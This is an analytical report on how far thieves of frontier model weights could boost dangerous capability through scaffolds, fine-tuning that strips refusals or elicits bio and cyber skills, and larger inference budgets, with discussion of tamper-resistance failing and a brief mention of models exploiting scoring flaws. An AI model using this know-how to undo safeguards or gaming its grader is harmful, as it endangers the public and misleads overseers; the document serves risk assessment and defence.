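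Using more tokens in a scaffold does not guarantee a better result either. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) compared three programming scaffolds and found that one used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another, while their success rates differed by at most eight percentage points. With 50 tasks, most of those differences could have been chance. When scores and costs do rise together, it may be hard to tell why. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tested four set-ups on a newer ARC benchmark made of interactive games, and each higher-scoring set-up also cost more. The extra inference may have improved the scores, but an agent that reaches a later level of a game also has more left to play, and so uses more tokens.

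Some scaffolds improve a model's performance while saving tokens. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a scaffold for long computer tasks that raised Claude Opus 4.7's mean score on 17 tasks involving games from 0.680 to 0.809 and reduced the number of tokens the model used. According to *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a survey of scaffolds that software revises automatically, such savings can come from deleting old tool results or catching an error before the model spends dozens of steps on it. A developer would not find these gains by raising the token limit in its tests, because they depend on a scaffold design that someone has to think of first.

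### Whether stronger weights gain more

Goemans and colleagues expect elaborate scaffolds to add more to strong models than to weak ones. If so, better scaffolds would widen a stolen frontier model's lead over freely available models and make its weights more valuable. If scaffolds instead added the same amount to every model, better ones would bring the stolen model closer to the capability threshold without changing its lead. The evidence that strong models gain more is mixed.

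Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, provides some of the best evidence that scaffolds affect an unchanged model's performance. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold mattered most for the strongest of the three Anthropic models, although Starace had expected stronger models to depend on it less. That model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 28 points higher in its best scaffold than in its worst, or 14 points higher when attempts affected by a software fault were included. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the difference was only six points. Starace also turned off the models' reasoning modes and did not equalise token use, and the simplest scaffold had a different set of tools, so the scaffolds' design may not account for all of the 28 points.

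*Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also found that weak models gain less from complicated arrangements. It tested designs with one to seven agents, and adding agents helped only if the underlying model was good enough. Even then, a design of moderate complexity gave the best results. In *LongHorizon-Harness*, by contrast, the same scaffold raised Opus's score by 0.129 and the weaker Qwen 3.7-Plus's by 0.209, though Qwen had more room to improve and used about three times as many tokens with the scaffold as without it.

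Cheaper models with scaffolds can also catch up with expensive models that have none. In *GVS5H* (2026), a scaffold with a manager and a team of workers improved every model's programming score but used about three times as many output tokens on average. With it, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next matched or beat a single call to Anthropic's Fable 5 for a tenth of the price. A thief would presumably give the stolen model a scaffold too, so this doesn't show that a cheaper model could replace it, but it does show how much comparing models without scaffolds can mislead.

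Kim and colleagues tested whether such catching up lasts. They had an AI agent rewrite the scaffold around a small model, then compared it with a larger model, or with the same model reasoning for longer, in the original scaffold. With one attempt per question on a test about criminal charges, the small model in its new scaffold beat a model about six times its size by 16 points. With 64 attempts per question, the larger model solved 60% of the questions at least once and the small one 56%. The new scaffold had mostly made the small model more reliable on questions it could already answer sometimes. A thief who can check the results and try many times gains less from this added reliability than from a scaffold that lets the model do new tasks.

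Hard tasks are the most relevant to a danger threshold. On the search test's hard questions, the larger model solved 78% at least once in 128 attempts. The small model solved 71% with the original scaffold and 71% to 73% with the improved ones. Better scaffolds helped more on hard tasks with simulated phone and computer applications, where they raised the share solved from 83% to 89–92%. Even the best result there only equalled that of the same model on its higher reasoning setting.

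This is partly reassuring for a developer with a model in storage, because it suggests that scaffolding alone may not get a weak model past a threshold defined by hard tasks. But open-weight models have the same limitation. If scaffolding can't make up for their weaker weights on the hardest tasks, a thief who needs to do those tasks still has a reason to steal a stronger model.

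## Fine-tuning a stolen model

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which scaffolding does not, so it could in principle give a stolen model abilities that no scaffold would get out of the original. The two best-documented cases had very different results. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 16% to 78% with a fairly small amount of further training. OpenAI tried hard to make one of its own models better at cyberattack, but its scores barely changed. Most of the difference probably comes from how much training of this kind each model had already had.

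### Three effects of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, bring out latent abilities, or add new ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes part of this distinction by listing undoing safety training separately from optimising a model for harmful uses. All three effects can raise a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities, but removing refusals doesn't make the model more capable.

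Fine-tuning can raise a model's test score without teaching it anything, by training it to stop refusing questions it could already answer. Something like this happened with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave it long-form questions about the stages of making a biological weapon. The ordinary version scored zero because it refused to answer. A version with further training scored above the human experts' baseline of roughly 20%.

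Training a model to stop refusing requests is not difficult. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) counts thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Wallace and colleagues got gpt-oss to refuse almost nothing without lowering its score on a general science test. Sometimes a model has no refusals to remove for a given set of dangerous tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it.

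Removing a model's safeguards matters more for bigger models. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues compared models of 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights with and without their safeguards, and found that the difference in dangerous capability widened with size. So the public can badly underestimate how dangerous a large model could be by looking at what it agrees to do. But a developer that tests a version which almost never refuses, as OpenAI's framework provides, has already counted this effect, so it adds nothing to the headroom.

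Bringing out ability is mostly a matter of making a model do reliably what it can already do now and then. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows how reinforcement learning does this. The model writes a group of G answers to the same question, and a checking program gives each answer a reward r. Training then favours or discourages each answer according to its advantage,

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

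where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. DeepSeek used groups of 16. In a simplified case where a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, suppose four of the 16 are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The model becomes more likely to write text like the four and less likely to write text like the twelve.

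Reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, because if all 16 answers to a question are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts will produce at least one success in about 81% of its groups of 16. At a success rate of 1%, that share falls to 15%, and at one in 10,000 it falls to less than 0.2%.

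Adding a new ability to a model usually requires training material it has never seen, such as unpublished research. The line between adding an ability and bringing out one the model already has is blurry, because a model that learns to solve easy problems reliably may start to solve harder ones occasionally, and training can then build on those successes. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe the usual view among researchers that fine-tuning can help a great deal with narrow tasks but mostly adjusts a model's general abilities without extending them much.

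Fine-tuning can push a stolen model past a capability threshold by bringing out ability it already has or by adding ability from somebody else's data. The difference doesn't matter to the thief, but it should matter to a developer trying to estimate how much fine-tuning could improve the model. Ability the model already has will often show up beforehand as an occasional success when testers run the same task many times, but those tests may give no warning of ability that depends on somebody else's data.

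### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous an attacker could make it. A developer whose weights might be stolen would ask nearly the same question, and Wallace and colleagues give the most thorough published answer.

They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of further training on it. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's most effective training methods. Few thieves are likely to have methods as good, so the study probably overestimated the attacker in this respect.

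They trained one version for biology and another for cybersecurity, and compared both with o3, a stronger OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its High threshold in both fields. They left out AI self-improvement, the third field OpenAI tracks, because they thought gpt-oss was far from the threshold and further training was unlikely to help much.

The biology version improved substantially on many tests. It still scored below o3 on three of the four main ones.

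| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models | Compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure practical knowledge | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 | Above a strong individual, below the experts' consensus answer |
| Long answers on making a biological weapon | Lower | No clear difference | Higher |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 | Lower |
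| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Lower | Clearly higher, even before the extra training | Lower |

The two tests on laboratory procedures mattered most. According to METR (2025), which reviewed OpenAI's methods, o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but the one on published procedures. That test was therefore especially important to whether OpenAI would rate a model High. OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training to address this weakness, but it still did worse than the experts. The median expert scored 42% on that test, according to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, and none of the models reached that score.

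SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks from new technology, ran four more biology tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser. The lead over R1, a free model, may be smaller than it looks because nobody had given R1 the same malicious fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated what the other open-weight models could do in the worst case.

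In cybersecurity, the extra training helped very little. The testers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises where the solver breaks into a program or system to find hidden text, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. Its score on those rose slightly, by no more than chance could explain, and OpenAI reports that it ended three points below o3.

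They also used five cyber ranges, where an attacker has to carry out an operation from start to finish. Every model, including o3, scored 0% without help, so the fine-tuned model could not complete even a fairly easy attack on its own. The paper implies that some models succeeded when given hints, while the model card states that none did.

The researchers then tried other methods, including training on successful transcripts from a stronger model and having gpt-oss choose the best of several possible next actions. None added more than four percentage points. They also estimated what sheer repetition would achieve, with the formula

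share solved after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α).

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. If α were 1, the attempts would be independent, and a smaller α means that extra attempts help less. Fitting this to their results, they estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public source code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts in private, but someone trying to break into a live system unnoticed probably couldn't.

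### Why biology improved and cybersecurity did not

This is the opposite of what one would expect from how reinforcement learning works, because hacking attempts are much easier to check automatically than laboratory procedures.

Wallace and colleagues explain that most of the biology gain came from the model no longer refusing and getting better at using a web browser. Neither change helped much in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tests. Even after training, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and it found something useful only 4% of the time. Facts from the web can help with a question about an obscure laboratory technique, but they seem to help much less with a puzzle designed to be new.

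Most of the failures in cybersecurity came from general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks, rather than a lack of hacking knowledge. The model wasted time on commands that ran too long, misused its tools, ignored hints, or abandoned a promising approach too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to overcome these weaknesses, so a much smaller effort of a few hundred more hacking exercises was unlikely to fix those that remained.

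So even the biology result overstates how much fine-tuning can add to the capabilities a developer has already measured. A developer that tests a version without refusals, connected to a browser, has already measured much of that gain. The rest comes from better use of the browser and from specialised data, and the study doesn't separate the two.

### What the study may have missed

The estimate could still be too low. Wallace and colleagues say their training data was fairly small and patchy. It included plenty of cryptography puzzles, for example, but no real zero-day flaws. Their scaffolds were basic, and other researchers had got better results from designs in which a model delegates work to copies of itself. They also relied on reinforcement learning, which mainly improves reasoning, but a lot of harm may depend on knowledge. An attacker might have got further with a second round of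 pre-training that included the dangerous material OpenAI had filtered out.

A criminal group might not be able to do better on any of these points, but an intelligence service with a stock of secret flaws could easily do better on the first.

METR, an outside reviewer, could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations and acted on 11 of the 22 from all outside reviewers. It declined to rerun every test with a scaffold that picks the best of many attempts, because it expected little benefit. METR was satisfied that OpenAI had at least partly addressed its six most urgent points, but OpenAI wouldn't disclose what scores it would have counted as High. A nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI approval over what METR published.

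The review also left out anyone with more resources than the assumed attacker. METR's example is a biology start-up that does major retraining for commercial reasons and publishes the resulting model, which other people could fine-tune further. Similarly, a capable thief could retrain a stolen model and pass it to a less capable one, who could fine-tune it further.

The study is still decent evidence that, in the summer of 2025, about a million dollars of further training would not have brought gpt-oss to OpenAI's High threshold. The attacker in the study had better training methods than almost any real one, and a large advantage in training may well make up for a mediocre scaffold. The study is weaker evidence about other models because of what happened to DeepSeek's.

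### From DeepSeek V3 to R1

DeepSeek finished pre-training V3 in late 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. It then trained the base model with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and logic problems with checkable answers, without using worked solutions written by people. The model generated answers, and the training rewarded it for correct ones in the right format. *DeepSeek-R1* calls the resulting model R1-Zero.

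On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition for school students, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the model answered each problem 16 times and gave its most common answer. The average human competitor scored much lower.

This training was small compared with pre-training. It ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. DeepSeek capped each attempt at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and at 65,536 after that. Even if every attempt had reached the limit, the model would have generated about 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of the number it was trained on in pre-training. Generating a token and then training on it takes more computation than training alone, so the share of computation could be somewhat higher, but still a few percent at most.

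Very little of this gain seems to come from new knowledge. DeepSeek thinks that the base model could already produce plausible solutions, because its pre-training text contained so much mathematics and code, and that reinforcement learning picked out the good ones. The model also learned to write far more before answering, checking its work and trying other approaches, so a good part of the gain depends on using more inference compute per question.

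The method made little difference to software engineering, where testing each attempt took so long that DeepSeek did little of this training. In fields without a reliable automatic check, such as writing, the model could learn to exploit flaws in the scoring instead of getting better at the task. The lack of a reliable check would affect biological weapons work much more than cyberattacks.

DeepSeek's result was not a special case. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that this sort of reasoning training lets a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. For example, $2 million of the new training on a $20 million base model would do as well as $2 million of the older kind on a $200 million one. Epoch AI warns that the figure is rough and depends on the test. Even so, the estimated gain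 is far larger than what the attacker in OpenAI's study got from gpt-oss with a budget of roughly the same size.

### Raw and finished models

The obvious explanation is that OpenAI had already put gpt-oss through extensive reinforcement learning before the study began, while DeepSeek's base model had had none. Wallace and colleagues did not expect dramatic changes from more of it.

The later stages of DeepSeek's work fit this explanation fairly well. After R1-Zero, the company built the final R1 from the same base model in several stages of training on examples and reinforcement learning. The last stage raised the AIME score only from 78.1% to 79.8%. *DeepSeek-R1* describes this stage's gains in mathematics and code as marginal, since most of the improvement had come earlier. That slightly understates the gain in code, because the model's rating on competitive programming problems rose from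 1,746 to 2,029 in the same stage. Further training of a finished model can still improve some skills, but it doesn't seem to produce another jump like the one from 16% to 78%.

Older evidence also points to small gains, but it is a poor guide to reasoning training because it predates it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that fine-tuning with 14.4% as much compute as the original training improves general performance by only about 2%. The examples they plot are models from 2021 and 2022. They propose that American regulators count fine-tuning toward a legal limit on training compute only when it exceeds 15% of the original amount. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning would almost certainly have fallen below that threshold.

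A developer that paused between pre-training and post-training would be storing a raw base model that tests as fairly weak, but a competent thief could improve it more than a model that had already been post-trained. Judged by its mathematics score alone, DeepSeek's V3 base model would have looked harmless to anyone worried about dangerous mathematical ability.

The developer could find out how capable the base model might become by post-training it, but that would create the more capable model it had paused to avoid making. It could instead extrapolate from earlier models, which is safer but less reliable.

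Storing only finished models wouldn't fully solve the problem, because developers normally keep the base model too, and a thief who took both could start from either. A model is also finished only by the standards of its time. According to Epoch AI, the reasoning methods that produced R1 appeared around September 2024, so anyone testing a base model that spring had no good way to allow for them. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase reasoning training tenfold every four months, though it expected in September 2025 that such growth could last little more than a year. If researchers kept publishing during a long pause, a model trained as far as anyone knew how in 2025 might look half-trained by the end of it.

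A thief may lack the skills to take advantage of this, since getting a base model to R1's level takes much more than rented chips. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't apply its new methods to GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, partly because doing so would have needed too many experiments and too much data. If that was hard for OpenAI, it would be very hard for a criminal group.

### Stronger models since gpt-oss

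No worst-case study as thorough as OpenAI's seems to have been published for the stronger open-weight models of 2026. Such a study would be useful. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did poorly on cybersecurity largely because it was bad at long tasks, but newer models are much better at them, so this limitation may no longer apply.

The British and American governments' AI testing bodies jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated attack against a company network that requires a long series of steps (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for cyberattack in June 2026, reached step 11. The leading American models averaged 28.5. The two bodies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company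 systems by itself if somebody directed it and gave it access to the network.

This test differed from OpenAI's, so the scores aren't directly comparable, and it measured the model without malicious fine-tuning. But reinforcement learning can improve a model that gets halfway through an attack by rewarding it for each further step, whereas a model that always fails at the start earns no reward to learn from. On the other hand, Kimi K3's developer had presumably already trained it hard on long tasks, which would leave less for an attacker to add. Without an experiment, we can't easily tell which effect would be larger.

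The results also mean that a model would have to be more capable to be worth stealing. In 2025, no free model could manage a network attack. A year later, a thief could download one that was competent against weak targets, so stolen weights would have to offer a good deal more than that. Wallace and colleagues saw a related danger in comparing each new model only with the best free one. Successive releases could each add a little capability and together take open-weight models over a threshold, without any single release looking responsible.

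### Defences built into the weights

A developer that expects theft could try to make the weights hard for a thief to improve. It could keep dangerous material out of the pre-training data, so that a thief has less to bring out by fine-tuning. It could also train the finished model so that harmful fine-tuning fails or takes much longer.

The best-known work on filtering training data is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues. According to *The Open-Weight Problem*, an essay on these risks, they removed material related to biological risk from the training text of models with 6.9 billion weights, and the models then did about as well on the subject as random guessing would. Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, say the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, although it also removed many harmless documents. They report that models trained on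 filtered data resist learning harmful behaviour from a small number of examples.

OpenAI had less encouraging results when it filtered hazardous material out of the pre-training data for gpt-oss and also cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. After both models were given the same training to stop them refusing requests, they did about equally well on biology. Halving the data on a subject is a much weaker measure than removing it, since a model may learn most of what it needs from the half that remains. The result therefore doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, but it does suggest that partial filtering gives little protection.

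Casper and colleagues think filtering training data works best when a developer removes a whole field of science or engineering. It works poorly for niche topics and for behaviors such as refusing requests or avoiding abuse. It is unclear whether filtering could work for cyberattacks, because the knowledge needed to attack a system is so close to the knowledge needed to defend it. A developer that removed both would have a much less useful programming model. It is also not known whether larger models, which learn more from each document, would need stricter filters or could infer dangerous facts from harmless ones.

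If a model's gains in biology come largely from looking things up, a thief could also replace some of the knowledge filtered out of its training data by giving it access to the web or to a private collection of papers. The filtered model might use that material less well than one trained on the subject.

Tamper-resistant training, meant to make a model withstand harmful fine-tuning, tends to hold up less well in other researchers' tests than in its developers' own. Developers often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing such claims, notes that the best defences of this kind last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. Developers tend to test against attacks they anticipated, and each group uses different attacks and measures, which makes the reported figures hard to compare. To address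 this, *TamperBench* applies nine attacks to 21 open-weight models. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) also finds that defences against malicious fine-tuning erode as training continues.

Several hundred steps of fine-tuning would hardly slow down a serious thief. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, and although steps in different set-ups aren't equivalent, the gap is large. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and they think the realistic aim is to make doing so burdensome. That might put off a lone criminal with a few rented chips. Even measuring the burden is difficult, since *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* finds it still unclear how to rigorously estimate a model's worst-case behaviour when somebody tampers with it.

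Filtering is the more promising of the two, but a developer has to decide on it before pre-training begins. It can't protect a model that is already in storage when the pause starts, so the developer would have to train a new one.

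## Spending more inference compute on each task

A thief with no training data and no skill at building scaffolds can still let a stolen model work longer on each task, which takes only chips or the money to rent them. In the notation used earlier, this raises the inference budget b without changing the weights or tools. The benefit depends mostly on the task. Larger budgets have raised scores considerably on hacking tests but hardly at all on medical questions.

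### Ways to use a larger budget

A reasoning model can write a longer chain of steps before it answers, but too long a chain can make its answers less accurate. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two open-weight models of 32 billion weights each on every problem from two years of the AIME mathematics competition, allowing them between 500 and 16,000 tokens per problem. Accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens and then declined.

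An agent can also work on one task for longer if its scaffold keeps the growing text within the model's context window, the limit on how much text the model can process at once. The usual method is compaction, in which the model summarizes its work so far when the text gets too long, and the scaffold replaces the older text with the summary. The agent can then continue for tens of millions of tokens, but it loses whatever the summary left out.

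A user can also run the same task from scratch many times and keep an attempt that works. Running the attempts in parallel on many chips uses the same number of tokens but gets the result sooner. The copies may share notes or divide up the work, like the teams of agents described earlier, but then their attempts are no longer independent.

### Repeated attempts and the need for a check

Suppose a model has a chance p of completing a task on any one attempt, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so

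chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p is 5%, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A tester who ran the task once or twice would probably see only failures and might conclude that the model can't do it, while a thief who ran it 20 times would probably succeed at least once. Even if p is 1%, 100 attempts give about a 63% chance of success.

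All of this assumes that the thief can recognise a success. If the model is right 5% of the time, a thief who can't tell which answers are right and picks one at random has a 5% chance of success, whether the model gives 20 answers or 20,000. Choosing the most common answer helps only if the right answer is the most common one, and an answer that turns up 5% of the time usually isn't.

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) tested repeated attempts on mathematics problems that had no automatic checker. Going from 100 attempts per problem to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 82.9% to 98.44%. But a user would still have to pick one answer for each problem. When the answer was picked by the methods tested, such as a majority vote, the same increase in attempts raised the score only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

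Most real checks are somewhere between perfect and useless. Let T be the chance that a check accepts a right answer, and F the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Someone who keeps trying until an answer passes will get a right one with probability

pT / (pT + (1 − p)F),

which *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) derives as a ceiling on accuracy. With p at 5%, T at 90% and F at 10%, the ceiling is 32%. Cutting F to 1% raises it to 83%. Further attempts can't raise it at all, because every new answer that passes has the same odds of being right.

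Running the same check repeatedly can even lower the ceiling. In an example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, 60% of wrong answers pass the check 75% of the time, and the other 40% pass it 5% of the time. A single check therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers. A majority vote over many checks would accept all of the first group and none of the second, or 60% of wrong answers. For a model that is right 40% of the time, with T at 90%, the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%.

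Programming has this problem too, since a program can pass its tests and still contain a bug. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that models solved the easy problems within a few attempts, and that programs that passed the tests on the remaining hard problems were more likely to be wrong. With a penalty for accepting a faulty program, extra attempts soon did more harm than good. A weak model therefore couldn't match a strong one just by trying more often.

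When an attack can be checked on a test machine, F is close to zero, so repeated attempts help almost as much as the first formula predicts. They help much less with work on a biological weapon, which has no comparable check outside a laboratory.

The formula also applies to each task separately, so average scores are hard to interpret. A model that scores 5% on a set of tasks might have a 5% chance of solving each one, and 20 attempts at each would then solve about 64% of the set. Or it might always solve the same 5% of tasks and never the rest, and repetition would then add nothing. Real models, including OpenAI's fine-tuned gpt-oss, fall between these cases because they tend to repeat their mistakes.

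### Hacking tests with larger budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published the most detailed measurements of how much larger inference budgets help models carry out cyberattacks. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from March 2026, covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. AISI ran them on two cyber ranges: a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over and an industrial control system that takes seven.

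Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens got models up to 59% further through the attack, and AISI saw no plateau. The operator needed no particular technical skill to get this gain. On the company network, the newest model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens, and a 59% gain on that would be nearly six more steps. The best single run reached step 22, which AISI judged equivalent to about six of the 14 hours a human expert would need. Models did poorly on the industrial system, where the most recent ones averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps and none got past the third.

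Newer models soon finished both ranges. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed the company network in six of ten attempts and the industrial system in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the company network in three of ten. No model AISI tested could complete that network with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have made them all look unable to carry out the attack. The ranges are easier than many real targets, because nobody defends them and the attacker starts with a foothold inside.

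AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports a joint study with Irregular, a company that tests the cyber abilities of AI models. Each organization tested models from November 2025 and earlier on part of its own private set of hacking tasks, with unusually large budgets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, each turn being one round of model output and response. Both used some form of compaction so that the agents could keep track of what they had done. The newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than testers usually allow, while older models gained less from the larger budgets.

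About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. With the 50-million limit, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's runs cost from less than $1 on easy tasks to nearly $100 on a few of the hardest. Thorough testing is expensive because it takes many tasks and several runs of each, but a thief may care about only one target.

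To show why this matters for safety decisions, AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could be enough to cross a capability threshold. The example fits the pattern AISI found, in which each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens takes about 4.6 doublings, so each would add a little over five points. The trend could well flatten before reaching 55%, but if it held, the next 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens, or about $250 at the average price above. Testers would hesitate to spend that much on every run of every task, but the price probably wouldn't deter a criminal group for long.

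AISI had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely, and it couldn't fully separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. It also cautions that METR's results suggest some software engineering tasks may not show the same steady gains.

Another measure of the effect is a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it completes with a given reliability, based on how long they would take a human expert. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, uses a reliability of 80%. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million, so 20 times the tokens let it handle tasks about six times as long. For the most capable models, the same increase raised the estimate from roughly two hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, since in May the longest task in AISI's set took an expert 12 hours.

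The likely reason is that longer tasks take more tokens, so a fixed cap cuts them off first. AISI roughly estimates that a job that would take a skilled human an hour takes an agent millions of tokens, and a week's work takes billions. The relationship held even for the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, so wasted tokens aren't the only explanation. AISI had kept the 2.5-million-token cap on its regular tests because it made models comparable over time. Without the cap, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

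Newer models also gained more from extra tokens than older ones did. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A weaker open-weight model can catch up with a stronger model if only the weaker one gets extra tokens, as DeepSeek-V3.2 did with Gemini 3 on several benchmarks. But if both get them, the stronger model will probably pull further ahead, which gives a well-funded thief more reason to steal it instead of downloading an open-weight model.

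### Subjects where the gains run out

Hacking is unusually well suited to spending more inference compute. To see how far the results extend, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Every run used the same simple scaffold, with compaction, and each task was run five times under each set of conditions. A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run. In half the runs it was told whether each answer was right, and in the other half it was told only that its answer had been saved.

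The table gives the average gain from raising the budget above the level that testers normally use.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks at a computer's command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
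| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The usual token budgets for software were already large, so the small gains there don't show that tokens are useless. On the same two software benchmarks, AISI found an improvement of about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

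HealthBench is the clearest case of extra compute failing to help. Every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and a budget more than 600 times larger added almost nothing. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, by running a program or trying an exploit, and a model giving medical advice has no similar check. McFadyen and colleagues are more cautious and think the models may lack the knowledge, or that the automatic grader or the scaffold may be holding the scores down.

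None of these benchmarks covers biological weapons. The medical results are probably a better guide to them than the hacking results, because answers in medicine and biology can't be checked quickly. If so, a thief with a large inference budget is less of a concern when the stolen model falls short of a biological threshold than when it falls short of a cyber threshold.

On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing repeated submissions raised the score by 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, but by only 9.3 points when they didn't. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong answer. Even the lower figure therefore overstates the benefit to a thief who can't check the answers, because the thief wouldn't know which submission to use.

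McFadyen and colleagues reused AISI's data on cyberattacks and found that all ten models tested on hacking exercises were still improving noticeably when they reached the 50-million-token limit. On the simulated company network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest model had stopped improving, apparently because the later steps were too hard for it, and the newest, Mythos Preview, had levelled off after completing most of the steps.

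Defenders may gain less than attackers from the same spending on inference. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, with BOTS v1, in which an agent investigates attacks using security records. Success on Cybench rose with both money spent and tokens used. On BOTS v1, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score while spending less than some of its rivals, and finding the right records mattered more than budget size. Two benchmarks are too few to show that this difference holds generally, but if it does, cheap inference would help an attacker with stolen weights more than it would help defenders.

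Results also depend on how a user divides the token budget. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short runs that used the same total number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, the long run solved 41.7% of tasks, while at least one of the ten short runs succeeded on 60.6%. On FrontierMath, the difference was under three percentage points, and three of the newest models did worse when the budget was split. Agents seem to need a long run to make progress on difficult mathematics and programming, so ten short runs may all stop too soon.

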